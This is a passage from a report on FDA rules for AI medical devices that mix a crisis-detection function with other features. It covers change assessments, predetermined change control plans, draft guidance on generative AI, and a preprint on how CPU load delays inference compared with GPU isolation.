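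If a patient dies after a missed alert, the manufacturer must file a report when the information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the death, even if nobody is sure which function failed and the manufacturer blames the booking feature.

### When a booking change needs a new submission

A manufacturer that changes the other function has to repeat the assessment. The FDA says the manufacturer should ask whether the change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the function the agency reviewed. If the effect could be harmful, the manufacturer uses separate FDA guidance to decide whether it must make a new submission. The table shows how this might work for four changes to the chatbot.

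| Change to booking | Likely effect on crisis detection | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the payment page | None | A note on file |
| Booking moves to its own servers | Faster crisis checks | A note on file, unless the labelling advertises the speed |
| A larger booking model shares the detector's GPU | Some alerts miss the five-second limit | Possibly a new submission |
| New labels for cancelled appointments | The detector misses some crises | Possibly a new submission |

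The manufacturer may be able to redesign a harmful change before release. If it translated the new cancellation labels back into the old ones for the detector, a note on file should be enough.

When the booking and crisis functions share models, data and servers, frequent booking updates require a lot of testing. If the booking team releases a new version every week and each one needs two days of crisis tests, testing takes 104 working days a year. With separate models, data and servers, updates would still need an assessment, but most assessments would be short.

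Manufacturers of AI devices can also get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that describe which changes a manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a manufacturer that follows such a plan does not need a new submission for certain planned changes. This could suit a crisis detector that the manufacturer retrains every three months and tests against fixed targets. A plan would be much harder to write for a model that an outside supplier updates, because the manufacturer may not know what will change.

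### The state of FDA guidance on AI

As of October 2026, the FDA had not finished its broader guidance on AI devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft from January 2025, which the agency marks "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as only a second-tier goal. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI.

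A crisis detector built on a large language model would have few precedents. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but as of June 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found none that used generative AI. A small classifier like Cerebral's would be closer to the devices the agency usually reviews.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to rank such devices by how independently they act and by the consequences of a wrong output. The paper also considers how to weigh the risk of escalating too few cases against the risk of escalating too many, the choice a hospital makes when it sets its alert threshold.

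The paper covers some forms of change that the 2020 questions do not mention. A generative device can behave differently after someone edits its prompt or guardrails, or a supplier updates the underlying model. Many manufacturers know little about how that model works, which makes errors hard to trace. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own. It also stresses that the paper sets no regulatory expectations, so the 2020 guidance is for now the firmer basis for designing a mixed product.

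### Correct answers that arrive too late

A medical AI system can pass an accuracy test and still be too slow when other software is running, as Akul Swami demonstrated in an April 2026 preprint, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*. He ran the image-recognition network MobileNetV2 separately on the GPU and the general-purpose processor (CPU) of the same small computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super. He assumed a device that needs ten results a second, which leaves 100 ms for each.

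Swami then added other workloads. The heaviest combination kept the CPU 75% busy and half the memory full, with four Bluetooth connections and continual disk writes. He ran the network on 500 images, ten times at each load level. The table gives the time per image in milliseconds.

| Other work on the computer | CPU version, average | CPU version, 99th percentile | GPU version, average |
|---|---|---|---|
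| None | 14.5 | 18.6 | 10.6 |
| CPU 25% busy | 33.4 | 111.4 | 10.6 |
| CPU 50% busy | 57.8 | 115.8 | 10.6 |
| CPU 75% busy | 73.7 | 122.1 | 10.6 |
| CPU 100% busy | 70.9 | 117.0 | 10.6 |
| Combined load | 104.0 | 165.1 | 10.6 |

The GPU version's 99th percentile stayed at 10.9 ms throughout. At the lightest load, the CPU version averaged a third of the limit but exceeded it on at least 1 image in 100, taking more than 111 ms. Under the combined load, even its average exceeded the limit. A device that received an image every 100 ms and needed 104 ms to process it would fall 4 ms further behind with each image. After a minute, or 600 images, it would be 2.4 seconds behind unless it skipped some.

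The outputs hardly changed under load. For each image, the network gives a probability for every possible label. Swami counted an output as unstable if any of these probabilities differed by more than 0.05 from its value without load. None did in 107,500 runs, and the largest shift was no more than 0.025. He concludes that both versions would pass an accuracy test. He did not measure how often the labels were right, but the inference is safe because answers that are nearly the same with and without load must be nearly equal in accuracy.

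The experiment provides less evidence about why the GPU version did better. Swami acknowledges that the two versions used different software and numerical precision, so isolation alone does not explain the gap. His GPU timing also includes preparing the image, while his CPU timing does not, which if anything understates the GPU's advantage.

The slowdown within the CPU version is stronger evidence because only the load changed, not the software or precision. Competition for the CPU and memory is therefore the likely cause, but Swami did not test whether reserving some CPU cores for the network would have prevented the slowdown. He also tested other GPU programs only separately from the combined load. He found no slowdown, but a device that draws graphics while its CPU and memory are busy might behave differently.

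It is also unclear how often this problem occurs in real devices. Swami cites a study of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices, 60 of which had been recalled. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and the figures he quotes do not show how many recalls involved late results.

He proposes that manufacturers check stability and timing together under load. In his test, no output may move by more than 0.05, and the 99th-percentile latency must stay within the device's time limit. He presents this as a way to meet the robustness requirements in the FDA's January 2025 draft, though a draft imposes none. The 2020 guidance already covers whether another function affects the processing time that the reviewed function needs, so a manufacturer that follows it has reason to run such a test now.

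The thresholds would still need clinical justification, as Swami says of his 0.05 limit. The timing rule may be too lenient for some devices, since it allows 1 result in 100 to be late.
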